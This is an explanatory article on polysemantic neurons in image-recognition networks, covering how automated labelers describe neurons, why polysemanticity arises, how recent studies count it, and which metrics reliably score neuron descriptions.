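# Polysemantic vision neurons and whether a single description can be correct

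## What is a polysemantic vision neuron, and how are vision neurons labelled?

An image-recognition network consists of layers of simple computing elements called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, which rises when certain things appear in the picture. Some neurons are easy to describe because their activation rises for dog heads, or for curves at one particular angle, and for little else. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers have built automated labelers that describe every neuron in a network, but most of these write a single phrase per neuron, which works well for a dog-head neuron and poorly for a polysemantic one.

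The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons by Distill's count. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They tested whether it actually detects some property that cats and cars share, such as a pair of round shiny things on a smooth surface, by adjusting the pixels of an image to increase the neuron's activation. Whatever appears in such an image is there because it activates the neuron. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property.

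A neuron can respond to several different-looking things without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that fires for dog heads facing left or right, which earlier layers detect separately before this neuron combines them. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron multifaceted, and reserve "polysemantic" for cases where the facets are unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to work by Nguyen and colleagues in 2016. Neuroscientists usually call similar behavior in brain cells mixed selectivity.

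*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, gives a stricter definition. A polysemantic neuron must have large activations for two distinct concepts, and changing those activations must alter the network's behavior with respect to both. The labelers described below all choose labels from activations alone, without testing the second condition.

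Polysemantic neurons cause problems well beyond labeling. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can consider individually.

### Activation maps and top images

In a convolutional network, a neuron is a small filter that slides across the image. At each position, it takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs within a small window and sets negative results to zero. The results form a grid called the activation map. In the labeling literature, the whole grid, or channel, counts as one neuron because every cell applies the same weights at a different place, though each cell could also be called a neuron.

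A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and carries a list of numbers for each patch through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between patches, and a small fully connected network, which processes each patch separately. A neuron here is one coordinate of that network's hidden layer, with one activation per patch. Arranged in image order, these activations again form a grid, so most of what follows applies to both architectures.

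Ranking images by a neuron's activation requires reducing each image's grid of activations to one number. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, take the mean over all positions, though they note that any other summary would do. The choice can change the ranking. In a seven-by-seven grid, a small cat face that produces an activation of 10 in four cells and 0 elsewhere has a mean of about 0.8, while a faint texture that produces an activation of 1 everywhere has a mean of 1. The texture therefore ranks above the cat, but would rank below it if the maximum were used. Oikarinen and Weng list the loss of spatial information as their method's main limitation compared with earlier work.

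A neuron's top images are the ones that activate it most strongly. They are quick to inspect but easy to trust too much. If 4e:55 responded slightly more strongly to cats than to cars, its fifteen top images could all be cats, and anyone looking at them would conclude that it responded only to cats.

### How a labeler works

A labeler first runs a probe dataset through the network and records each neuron's activations. It then selects the images, or regions of images, where the neuron is most active. Next, it takes candidate words from either a fixed vocabulary or a model that generates text. Finally, it scores the candidates against the selection, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the label. Three labelers published between 2017 and 2022 carry out these steps quite differently, but all of them give each neuron a single label.

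*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels neurons using images in which people have already outlined the concepts. The dataset, Broden, marks objects, parts, materials, textures, colors and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and the labels can come only from this fixed list of concepts. For each neuron, the method finds the activation level that only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset exceed. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image, marks the regions above that level and measures their overlap with each concept's outlined regions as intersection over union. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if this score exceeds 0.04.

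Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one neuron may pass this test for several concepts, but they kept only the top-ranked one for their analysis. Suppose a cat-and-car neuron scored 0.07 for cats and 0.06 for cars. Both scores would clear the threshold, but the published label would be only "cat", even though the method had also detected cars.

Their check with human raters would not have caught this either. Raters saw 15 highlighted regions per neuron and answered whether a phrase described most of them, so "cat" would pass if eight regions showed cats, whatever was in the other seven. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier that the team had trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, against 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The team also left out of the comparison every neuron whose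 human-written phrase raters had rejected (62 of 256 in the last layer), and polysemantic neurons were probably overrepresented among those.

The same work gives a good reason to label neurons. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to that last layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, and undoing it makes the network classify exactly as before. Yet the rotated units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. Individual neurons therefore match nameable concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures of neurons do.

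A fixed vocabulary cannot name what is missing from it. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced it with free text. Their labeler, MILAN, represents a neuron by 15 top images, with masks over the regions where the neuron fired. To obtain training data they showed such sets to people and asked what the regions had in common, with three people for each of about 20,000 neurons. One model learned from the answers how likely a person is to give description *d* for a set of regions *E*. Another learned how likely *d* is for any neuron at all. MILAN picks the description that maximizes

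log p(*d* | *E*) − λ log p(*d*), with λ = 0.2.

The second term penalizes phrases that would fit almost anything. After MILAN was trained only on convolutional neurons, its descriptions of transformer neurons matched human descriptions about as well as its descriptions did when it was moved from one convolutional architecture to another.

MILAN's annotators were asked what fifteen regions have in common, which assumes that the regions share a concept. Because the annotators answered in free text, they could still name several concepts. The paper refers to one neuron as "dog faces and cupcakes", but MILAN's label for it leaves out the cupcakes. For another neuron, people wrote "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", and MILAN produced "Noodle dishes".

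These omissions matter in practice because people use labels to search for neurons. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on images with the class name printed in the corner, then looked for neurons whose labels contained "text", "word" or "letter". Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on test images with misleading captions. The search would have missed a neuron that responded to both lettering and window grilles if its label mentioned only the grilles. The team also reports that deleting neurons whose labels combine very dissimilar words hurt accuracy less than deleting neurons at random. This may mean that polysemantic neurons matter less to the network, but the result deserves some caution because those neurons were identified only by their labels, which sometimes omit part of what a neuron responds to.

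CLIP-Dissect labels neurons using CLIP, and needs no outlines or annotators. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, whose outputs are similar when the text fits the image. Any collection of images can serve as the probe dataset, and any list of words as the vocabulary, which by default is the 20,000 most common English words. The method uses CLIP to compute how well each word fits each image, then picks the word whose pattern of fit best matches the neuron's pattern of activation. It labeled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for Network Dissection.

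The assumption of one concept is easiest to see here, because it is in the formula. In the basic version of the score, the fit of a word *t* to a set of top images *B* is a product over the images:

p(*t* | *B*) = ∏ p(*t* | *x*), for all *x* in *B*.

Oikarinen and Weng define this quantity as the probability that all images in the set have the concept. For example, a neuron's top ten images might be five of cats and five of cars. If the word "cat" has probability 0.9 on each cat image and 0.01 on each car image, the product is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. A vague word such as "shiny", with probability 0.1 on every image, scores higher, at 10⁻¹⁰. A further term then penalizes words that fit many neurons in the layer, but it does not restore the score that "cat" lost on the car images.

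Oikarinen and Weng use a less strict version, which gives each of the top 100 images a probability of belonging to the set, from 0.998 for the first image down to 0.97 for the hundredth. A complete mismatch far down the list therefore multiplies the score by 0.03 instead of by zero. This gives a word that fits only half the images a better chance of being chosen, but it would still be the only label, so the other half of the images would go without one.

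Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the last layer of the classifier, where every neuron stands for one class and the correct label is the class name. Given the 1,000 class names to choose from, CLIP-Dissect labelled 95% of these neurons correctly. This is weak evidence about neurons like 4e:55, because training has tied each last-layer neuron to a single class. On 500 randomly chosen neurons, the labels were a good match 65.5% of the time. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that some neurons may do different things at different levels of activation, and that current methods, including their own, mostly miss this.

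In 2026, Barez and colleagues classed all three methods as early work, which assumed that some neurons respond to a single concept. Much research has since moved from neurons to other directions in a layer's activation space, commonly those found by sparse autoencoders. Such a direction also has an activation on every image, so a labeler can apply the same steps to it.

### Why polysemantic neurons arise

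Polysemanticity has two main explanations. The first, superposition, is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Each concept is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and the resulting interference does little harm if the overlapping concepts rarely appear together. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a dedicated car neuron and the next spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues argue from theory and experiments for a second explanation, which applies even when there are enough neurons for every concept. Random starting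 weights can assign two concepts to the same neuron by chance, and training then strengthens the overlap. They propose this alongside superposition, since both could operate in the same network.

The evidence so far covers less than either explanation claims. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks and found both polysemantic neurons and clean ones, as in real networks. They expect superposition to occur in real networks too, but are much less certain that the geometry and learning dynamics of their toy models will carry over. Lecomte and colleagues have shown that accidental overlap can happen even when a network has more neurons than it needs, but we don't yet know how much of the polysemanticity in large vision networks it explains. The idea that superposition is the main cause in those networks is still a hypothesis, even though many researchers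 use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably, a habit criticized in the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when the directions representing different concepts are perpendicular. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating these directions away from the neurons is enough. With two neurons and two concepts, a 45-degree rotation makes each neuron respond equally to both concepts, although the directions are still perpendicular and a later layer can separate them perfectly. We therefore can't tell from a neuron's response to cats and cars which of these causes produced it, but the cause affects how useful a label is. If the car signal is spread over dozens of neurons, "car fronts" may be a true description of each of them and still a poor guide to where the network represents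 cars.

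## How many vision neurons are polysemantic, and what counts as one concept?

Published counts of polysemantic neurons differ so widely that they can't all be measuring the same thing. Mu and Andreas sorted units by hand and classed 31% as polysemantic. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, found signs of stronger polysemanticity in a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in one layer of an image classifier. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, reported about 85%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports averages of 3 to 16 concepts per direction in the last layer of different CLIP models, but each direction mixes many neurons.

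The estimates differ partly because La Rosa and colleagues looked at a neuron's whole range of activations, while most labelers look only at the strongest ones. A neuron that responds strongly only to cars may respond weakly to many other things, so including weak activations raises the count.

For the *PURE* figure, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues split each neuron's top 100 images into two clusters and checked how much more alike the images within a cluster were than before the split. Splitting almost any collection in two, even one of dog photographs, leaves the images in each group more alike, so this figure depends instead on how large an increase counts as two concepts. Every count needs a decision like this about where one concept ends and the next begins.

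### Where one concept ends

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) inspected neurons in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, by looking at the 50 inputs that activated each neuron most. They class a neuron that responds to airplanes and airports as monosemantic, and one that responds to donuts and carrots as polysemantic. They acknowledge that the line isn't always clear, because "airplane" and "airport" could count as two concepts or as one, aviation. Donuts and carrots could likewise count as one concept, food.

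Language-model researchers have the same problem. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes the same distinction as Olah and colleagues, between things that share a meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and things that don't, such as dice and poetry, but notes that "shared meaning" is a subjective test. Barez and colleagues add that the concepts only appear unrelated "from a human perspective". Their definition of a concept includes those with no natural human description, which they note researchers have barely explored. Some neurons that look polysemantic may therefore respond to a single concept that we have no word for.

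Clustering algorithms still depend on human judgment, mostly in the choice of a setting. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) arranges the inputs that most activate a language-model neuron in a tree, with similar inputs on nearby branches, and stops merging branches once they are more than 0.5 apart. A lower cutoff would give more meanings per neuron, and the neuron itself doesn't determine which cutoff is right.

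In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm that infers the number of clusters from how densely the points are packed. Each point records which neurons in the previous layer drove the activation for an image, so two images belong to different concepts if different neurons drove it. This criterion is reasonable, but it could count left-facing and right-facing heads as separate concepts in InceptionV1's multifaceted dog-head neuron. Bağcı and colleagues call monosemanticity "inherently hard to measure".

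A broader concept can at least be checked against the rest of its category. If the airplane-and-airport neuron responds to aviation, it should also respond to helicopters, hangars and pilots. If it doesn't, "airplanes and airports" is the more accurate description, and the neuron responds to either two concepts or one narrow one. The top 50 inputs aren't enough to test this, because images of helicopters that produce only a moderate response wouldn't be among them. Two recent attempts to estimate how many vision neurons are polysemantic omit this check, and they divide concepts in very different ways.

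### Counting words: Concept Polysemanticity Entropy

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, describe what a neuron responds to in single words and measure how much the words vary. Their method, Chain-of-Explanation, selects 15 image patches per neuron by relevance, an estimate of how much the neuron contributed to the network's output, instead of by activation alone. The vision-language model GPT-4o receives all 15 together and identifies objects or attributes that recur in at least five of them. It then describes each patch in exactly three words, called concept atoms. The prompt suggests 13 kinds of atom, including object category, scene, color, texture, material and position. If a patch has fewer than three of the shared properties, GPT-4o fills the remaining places with properties specific to that patch.

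Next, an entailment model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another, merges atoms with the same meaning, such as "barrier" and "fence". As the paper describes it, this step also merges pairs rated neutral, where neither word implies or contradicts the other. That would merge "shark" with "water", but the published examples keep such atoms apart, so the code is presumably stricter.

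The score depends on how often each atom occurs. Let *nᵢ* be the count of atom *i* among the 45 words (15 patches with three words each) and *P* the number of distinct atoms left after merging. If *P* is below 15, the method adds dummy atoms with a count of one each until there are 15, and *Pad* is the number added. Then

*pᵢ* = *nᵢ* / (45 + *Pad*)

*H* = −∑ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log(*P* + *Pad*)

where the sum includes the dummy atoms. *H* is the Concept Polysemanticity Entropy. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all atoms are equally common, and falls when a few dominate. Because of the division, it measures how evenly the atoms are spread more than how many there are. A neuron with 15 atoms that occur three times each scores 1, and so does a neuron with 45 atoms that occur once each.

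Yu and colleagues added the dummy atoms because a neuron with 15 nearly identical patches would otherwise get the worst possible score. Suppose GPT-4o describes all 15 patches as "shark, blue, water". Without padding, each atom has a probability of 1/3, which is a perfectly even distribution and so gets the worst score. With padding, *Pad* is 12, each real atom has a probability of 15/57, and each dummy atom has a probability of 1/57. The entropy is 1.905 (in natural logarithms), the divisor is log 15 = 2.708, and the score is 0.70.

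That is better than 1 but still high for a neuron that is about as consistent as one could hope to find. If GPT-4o gives three different words for every patch, no neuron can score below 0.70 unless the entailment model merges some of those words. Yu and colleagues report scores from about 0.5 to 1, so 0.70 is well inside the range.

A more serious problem is that the color, object and setting of one scene count as separate atoms. The table applies the formula to the shark neuron and two other invented neurons.

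| What the 15 patches show | Atoms and counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharks in blue water | shark, blue, water: 15 each | 0.70 |
| Eight cats and seven cars | cat, fur, whiskers: 8 each; car, metal, wheel: 7 each | 0.85 |
| Dogs of three colors in three settings | dog: 15; brown, black, white, grass, snow, sofa: 5 each | 0.85 |

The cat-and-car neuron gets the same score as the dog neuron, even though the cat-and-car neuron is polysemantic by anyone's standard. The dog neuron responds to dogs, and its patches differ only in coat and background.

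The paper's best-known number is an average of 13 atoms per channel in ResNet152, a large image classifier. Yu and colleagues scored 3,840 neurons from the output layers of the network's four stages. That number matches the last stage, which had the lowest average, 12.7. The third stage had the highest, 18.3, so 13 understates the average for the whole network. But both 13 and 18.3 are much too high as counts of unrelated meanings, because a neuron that responds to one kind of object in one kind of scene already has about three atoms.

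The entropy score also peaks in the third stage and is lower in the shallowest and deepest stages. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that networks represent elementary and abstract concepts more cleanly than intermediate ones. They also found that deeper networks had higher scores, and concluded that more complex models are harder to interpret. However, the score fell with depth when they picked the patches by activation instead of relevance, so it is hard to treat the trend as a fact about the networks.

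To validate the score, Yu and colleagues sampled 300 pairs of neurons and asked people which neuron in each pair was more polysemantic. The majority agreed with the score on 75% of the pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. But the instructions told people to count common concepts using the same 13 kinds of property and five-image minimum as GPT-4o's prompt, so the result shows that GPT-4o applies these rules roughly as people do. The experiment didn't test whether people who had never seen the rules would call the same neurons polysemantic.

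Chain-of-Explanation also uses the atoms to explain individual predictions. For a given image, it finds the neurons most relevant to the prediction, about three per layer. A language model then chooses the atom for each neuron that best fits a caption of the image, so the same neuron could be labeled "shark" for one photo and "yellow" for another. GPT-4o rated the explanations for accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding, with up to two points for each. Choosing atoms to fit each image raised the average total from 3.25 to 5.06 out of 6 on 500 images, and human raters gave a similar increase on 100 images, from 3.34 to 5.04. Without this choice, the atoms did no better than single labels from CLIP-Dissect, which scored 3.31 in the same test.

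The improvement is large, but mainly in how well the explanation fits the picture. The model that chooses the atom works from a caption, so it will pick "shark" for a photo of a shark even if the neuron was responding to the blue background. Yu and colleagues left faithfulness to the network out of the ratings, arguing that existing methods for finding the relevant neurons already provide it. Those methods can identify which neuron mattered, but not which of its atoms was responsible on that image. Covering the shark and measuring the activation again would be a more direct test.

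### Counting clusters: the Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, ask whether a neuron's strongest patches fall into separate groups. They take the 50 patches that most activate each neuron in the last two stages of ResNet-50 (layer3 and layer4), using images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set with 200 classes. CLIP's image encoder turns each patch into a point, and a clustering algorithm divides the points into two to five groups. The index combines three scores:

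- *S*, separation, compares each patch's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The number of groups that gives the highest average is the one used.
- *Q*, class alignment, measures how well the groups match the class labels of the source images, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.
- *D*, distinctness, takes the average position of each group, finds the two text prompts closest to it in CLIP and subtracts the lower similarity from the higher. It is the average of this gap over the groups.

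Each score could be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare it with a null distribution, the scores that the same procedure gives on data without the structure in question. They express the real score as a number of standard deviations above the null average and convert this to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three values:

PSI = *Ŝ* × *Q̂* × *D̂*

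A neuron at chance level on all three scores gets 0.125, and only one that does well on all three comes close to 1.

For layer4, the index separated real neurons from null data with an AUROC of 0.987, meaning that a randomly chosen real neuron outscored a randomly chosen null one 98.7% of the time. For layer3, the AUROC was 0.940. This is evidence that the strongest patches of real neurons have some structure, but it doesn't show how many neurons are polysemantic. Gupta and Kumar set no cutoff and give no percentage.

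The null for *S* also has a problem. It consists of the same points after a random rotation, which leaves all the distances between them unchanged, as the paper points out. The separation score depends only on those distances, so rotated and original points should score the same, apart from randomness in the clustering, and *Ŝ* should be near 0.5 for every neuron. Yet the paper reports that *Ŝ* alone separates real neurons from null data perfectly in layer4. It says this is because rotation destroys the geometric structure, which contradicts its point that rotation preserves distances. The code may differ from the description, but until someone checks, the combined results are hard to trust.

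Another weakness of *D* is that it never compares the groups with one another. Two groups of dog faces would both score well if "dog" were clearly the best prompt for each, even though they represent one concept. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* by splitting a neuron's examples into two groups and scoring how far the groups' meanings diverge. They also tried scoring how much more coherent the examples become after a split, which is close to the *PURE* approach, but this did worse in their user study.

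Unlike Yu and colleagues, Gupta and Kumar intervened on the images. For ten high-scoring neurons in layer4, they replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range, while a patch from an unrelated neuron lowered it. Pasting a same-group patch elsewhere in the image barely changed the activation at the original position. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the groups are causally real.

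But a patch from the neuron's other group also lowered the activation. If the neuron responds to both cats and cars, replacing a cat with a car should keep it active, especially since both patches come from its top 50. The new patch may have clashed with the surrounding image. The result shows that the neuron distinguishes between the groups, but it is weaker evidence that the neuron responds strongly to each.

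The ranking of neurons is also unstable. Gupta and Kumar call it robust, but the rank correlation between runs with 50 and 40 patches per neuron was only about 0.42, and between runs with 50 and 10 it was 0.21. Swapping the text encoder gave a correlation of 0.21 for *D*. They report that most high-scoring neurons split best into two or three groups, but the search started at two, so it could not have found a single concept.

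### Where the two measures disagree

The two measures give conflicting results for the last stage of ResNet-50. Yu and colleagues find the highest entropy in the intermediate stages, as in ResNet-152, and the lowest in the last. Gupta and Kumar find the last stage more polysemantic than layer3, the stage before it, with a median score above layer3's 75th percentile. The studies use different probe images and choose patches differently, which may explain part of the conflict, but the difference in definitions alone could produce it.

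If a neuron's strongest patches are a jumble of unrelated textures, colors and object parts, GPT-4o would need many different words for them, so the entropy would be close to 1. The Polysemanticity Index would still be low, because the patches form no clean groups. A neuron with one tidy group of bird wings and another of car wheels would have a moderate entropy and a high index. Gupta and Kumar report that high-scoring neurons in layer4 tend to respond to whole objects and object parts, and those in layer3 to textures and simple patterns. Objects are easier to name and match the class labels better, so an index that increases with both will tend to be higher in the last stage.

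*Q* also depends on how the dataset's class labels divide concepts. If a dog neuron's top patches separated into terriers and retrievers, *Q* would be high, because those are different classes in the dataset. If the dataset had a single "dog" class, the same patches would give a *Q* of zero. Someone choosing the layer that most needs multiple labels per neuron would pick layer3 based on the entropy but layer4 based on the index.

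## What would make a description of a neuron correct?

Counting a neuron's concepts doesn't establish whether any particular description of it is true. The label "cat face", for example, could mean that cat faces activate the neuron and other images don't. It could also mean that the network computes the activation from the parts of a cat's face, such as eyes and whiskers, or that the activation makes the network more likely to answer "cat".

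A description of a neuron can make claims about which inputs activate it, what inside the network causes it to activate, and how it affects the output. It can be right about one of these and wrong about another. If cats are the only whiskered animals in the probe dataset, a neuron that detects only whiskers will fire on nearly every cat face and on little else, so "cat face" describes its inputs well but its cause badly. If later layers give the neuron almost no weight, the description is also wrong about its effect.

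Olah and colleagues checked all three for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The images that most activate these neurons contain curves at the expected angle, and as an image rotates, one detector stops firing and the detector for the next angle starts. For the cause, they worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the weights, then set new weights by hand to follow it and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. For the effect, they found that the later neurons that rely on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes. They don't rule out that some other, rare stimulus also activates the detectors.

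Most labelers deal only with inputs. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define an input-based description as a readable approximation of the function from an image to the neuron's activation. An output-based description approximates the function from the neuron's activation to the network's output, with the other neurons in the layer unchanged. They consider the two functions equally important and suggest that a neuron may need a different description for each.

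Experiments on language models support treating claims about a neuron's inputs separately from claims about its effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared descriptions based on activating inputs with descriptions based on effects. Each kind did better on tests of what it was based on, by margins of up to 15 to 30%. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates as claims about inputs and little or no success as claims about causal role.

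"A or B" can be a correct description of which inputs activate a neuron, even when A and B have nothing in common. Similarly, if a dashboard light comes on for low oil or an open door, "low oil or open door" completely describes when it comes on. Later layers receive only one number from the neuron at each position in the image, so an activation of 5 from a cat is identical to an activation of 5 from a car. Later layers may still be able to tell cats from cars, but only by combining this neuron with others. The neuron's effect on later layers can therefore depend on the other neurons' activations, so "A or B" is less informative about that effect than about the inputs.

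### Precision, recall and IoU

Three scores measure how well a label matches the images that activate a neuron. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. Recall is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the label. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. These definitions use the label to predict the neuron's activation. Some papers instead treat the neuron as a detector for the label, which swaps precision and recall.

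Suppose a neuron fires on exactly 200 of the 10,000 images in a probe dataset, 100 of cat faces and 100 of car fronts. Suppose also that the description "animal or vehicle" fits 1,000 of the images, including those 200.

| Label | Images that fit | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Animal or vehicle | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cat face or car front | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

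Precision alone can't separate "cat face" from the full description, and recall alone can't separate "animal or vehicle" from it. IoU penalizes both mistakes.

These scores depend on which images count as activating the neuron. If cats activate it more strongly than cars, its top 100 images are all cat faces, and a test on those images alone gives "cat face" a perfect score. IoU doesn't prevent this. If only the top 1% of images count as active, "cat face" scores 1 on all three measures, and the precision of "cat face or car front" falls to 0.5. Using more top images helps somewhat. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model classified fewer neurons as monosemantic when it was given more of their top images. The section on weighted sums covers a separate problem, which is how little of a neuron's effect the top images account for.

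### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Researchers have scored labels in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that the evaluations in 19 studies mostly reduce to the same calculation, which compares a list of the neuron's activations with a list recording where the label applies. The evaluations differ in the formula used to compare the lists, who or what decides where the label applies, the unit compared (whole images, pixels or words), and the probe dataset.

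They then tested 18 formulas, or metrics, by damaging correct labels and checking whether the score fell. The missing-labels test makes a label too narrow by removing each image from it with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test makes the label too broad by adding random images until it covers about twice as many. Each metric's result is the share of neurons whose score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

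The team ran both tests in eight settings:

- **ImageNet:** 1,400 last-layer neurons of a vision transformer, which stand for classes and broader categories, and 2,048 neurons from the last stage of ResNet-50.
- **Places365, a dataset of scenes:** 365 last-layer neurons and 512 last-stage neurons of ResNet-18.
- **CUB-200, a dataset of birds with annotated attributes such as wing color:** 112 neurons that a network had learned to match to these attributes, and 112 detectors trained on CLIP's output.
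- **Web text:** the last-layer neurons for the 500 most common tokens (words or word pieces) in GPT-2 small and in GPT-2 XL.

The labels came from each dataset's annotations. The team also simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly, with concepts ranging from very common to very rare. To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% on both tests, for both real and simulated neurons. The table gives the averages for real neurons. "Covered" images are those that fit the label.

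| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Pearson correlation of activation and label | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | The same, without subtracting the averages | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| AUPRC | Precision averaged over levels of recall | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
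| IoU | Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Recall | Share of active images covered | 98.7% | 0% | Favors broad labels |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of accuracy on active and on inactive images | 98.7% | 53.7% | Favors broad labels |
| AUC | Chance that an active image fits the label better than an inactive one | 95.0% | 59.2% | Favors broad labels |
| Top-and-random correlation | Correlation on a sample of half top, half random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | Favors broad labels |
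| Precision | Share of covered images that are active | 45.7% | 99.8% | Favors narrow labels |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Mean of accuracy on covered and on other images | 64.2% | 99.5% | Favors narrow labels |
| Inverse AUC | Chance that a covered image has a higher activation than another image | 52.8% | 100% | Favors narrow labels |
| Mean activation difference | Mean activation on covered images minus the mean on the rest | 59.8% | 99.3% | Favors narrow labels |
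| Accuracy | Share of images where neuron and label agree | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails both |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation of ranks | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fails both |
| Top-and-random Spearman | Correlation of ranks on the half-and-half sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fails both |
| WPMI | Fit to the top images minus a penalty for common labels | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with neuron and label swapped | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |

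Recall depends only on the images that activate the neuron, so it doesn't fall when a label also covers images that don't. Most human studies of labels, including those for Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, measured recall or something close to it, because raters then only need to look at top images. Precision doesn't reliably detect a label that is too narrow. Removing half of a label's images at random leaves the share that activate the neuron about the same, so precision falls only by chance, in roughly half of the neurons.

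Many of the other failures happen because most concepts are rare. In the 10,000-image example, the 800 images that "animal or vehicle" wrongly covers are 80% of the images it covers but only 8% of the 9,800 inactive ones. Balanced accuracy uses the 8%, so it gives "animal or vehicle" 0.96 and "cat face" only 0.75. Mean activation difference instead favors labels that are too narrow. The 100 car fronts that "cat face" misses are half of the active images but only 1% of the images outside the label, so they barely raise the average activation of those images. If the neuron's activation is always 0 or 1, "cat face" scores 0.99 and "animal or vehicle" scores 0.2. Plain accuracy is worse still. If the dataset contained no violins, the label "violin" would score 0.98 because it would be right about every inactive image.

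Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Doubling the size of a correct label lowers balanced accuracy by γ / (2(1 − γ)), where γ is the share of images with the concept. The drop is 0.056 at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0.001, the frequency of a single ImageNet class, it is 0.0005, too small to count. Balanced accuracy passed both tests on the bird dataset, where every attribute appeared in at least 5% of the images.

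Top-and-random sampling makes an otherwise good metric poor. For "animal or vehicle", the correlation is 0.43 over all 10,000 images, but it would be around 0.92 in a sample of 25 top images and 25 random ones, because only about two of the random images would be animals or vehicles that leave the neuron inactive. Studies of language-model neurons and sparse-autoencoder features have often used samples like this.

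Tests on generated images are biased toward narrow labels. Researchers generate images from a label and compare the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary images. Some ordinary images may also fit the label without being marked as matches, so researchers tend to choose metrics that tolerate unmarked matches, such as inverse AUC. Those metrics also tolerate a label that leaves out half of what the neuron responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated images and recall with human raters, then combining the two.

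### How far the passing metrics can be trusted

Passing is a minimum requirement, and one poor result is not visible in the averages. On the last layer of the Places365 network, IoU and F1 fell for only 56.8% of neurons in the missing-labels test. A likely reason is the activation threshold, which the team tuned separately for each setting. If only four of a class's 100 images count as active, the correct label has an IoU of 0.04. Removing half the labels leaves about two active images among the 50 still labeled, so the IoU barely changes.

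The missing-labels test also differs from the case of real polysemantic neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic neuron as an "or" of several concepts, and count a label that names only one of them as too narrow. But their test removes images at random, so a "cat face or car front" label would lose cats and cars equally. Recall passes the test because it falls when this happens. A labeler that overlooks cars would remove only cars, and if the top images are all cats, recall on those images would stay at 1. The team repeated the test using real subcategories instead of random halves and got similar results, but a subcategory such as one group of dogs is still closely related to the rest of its category.

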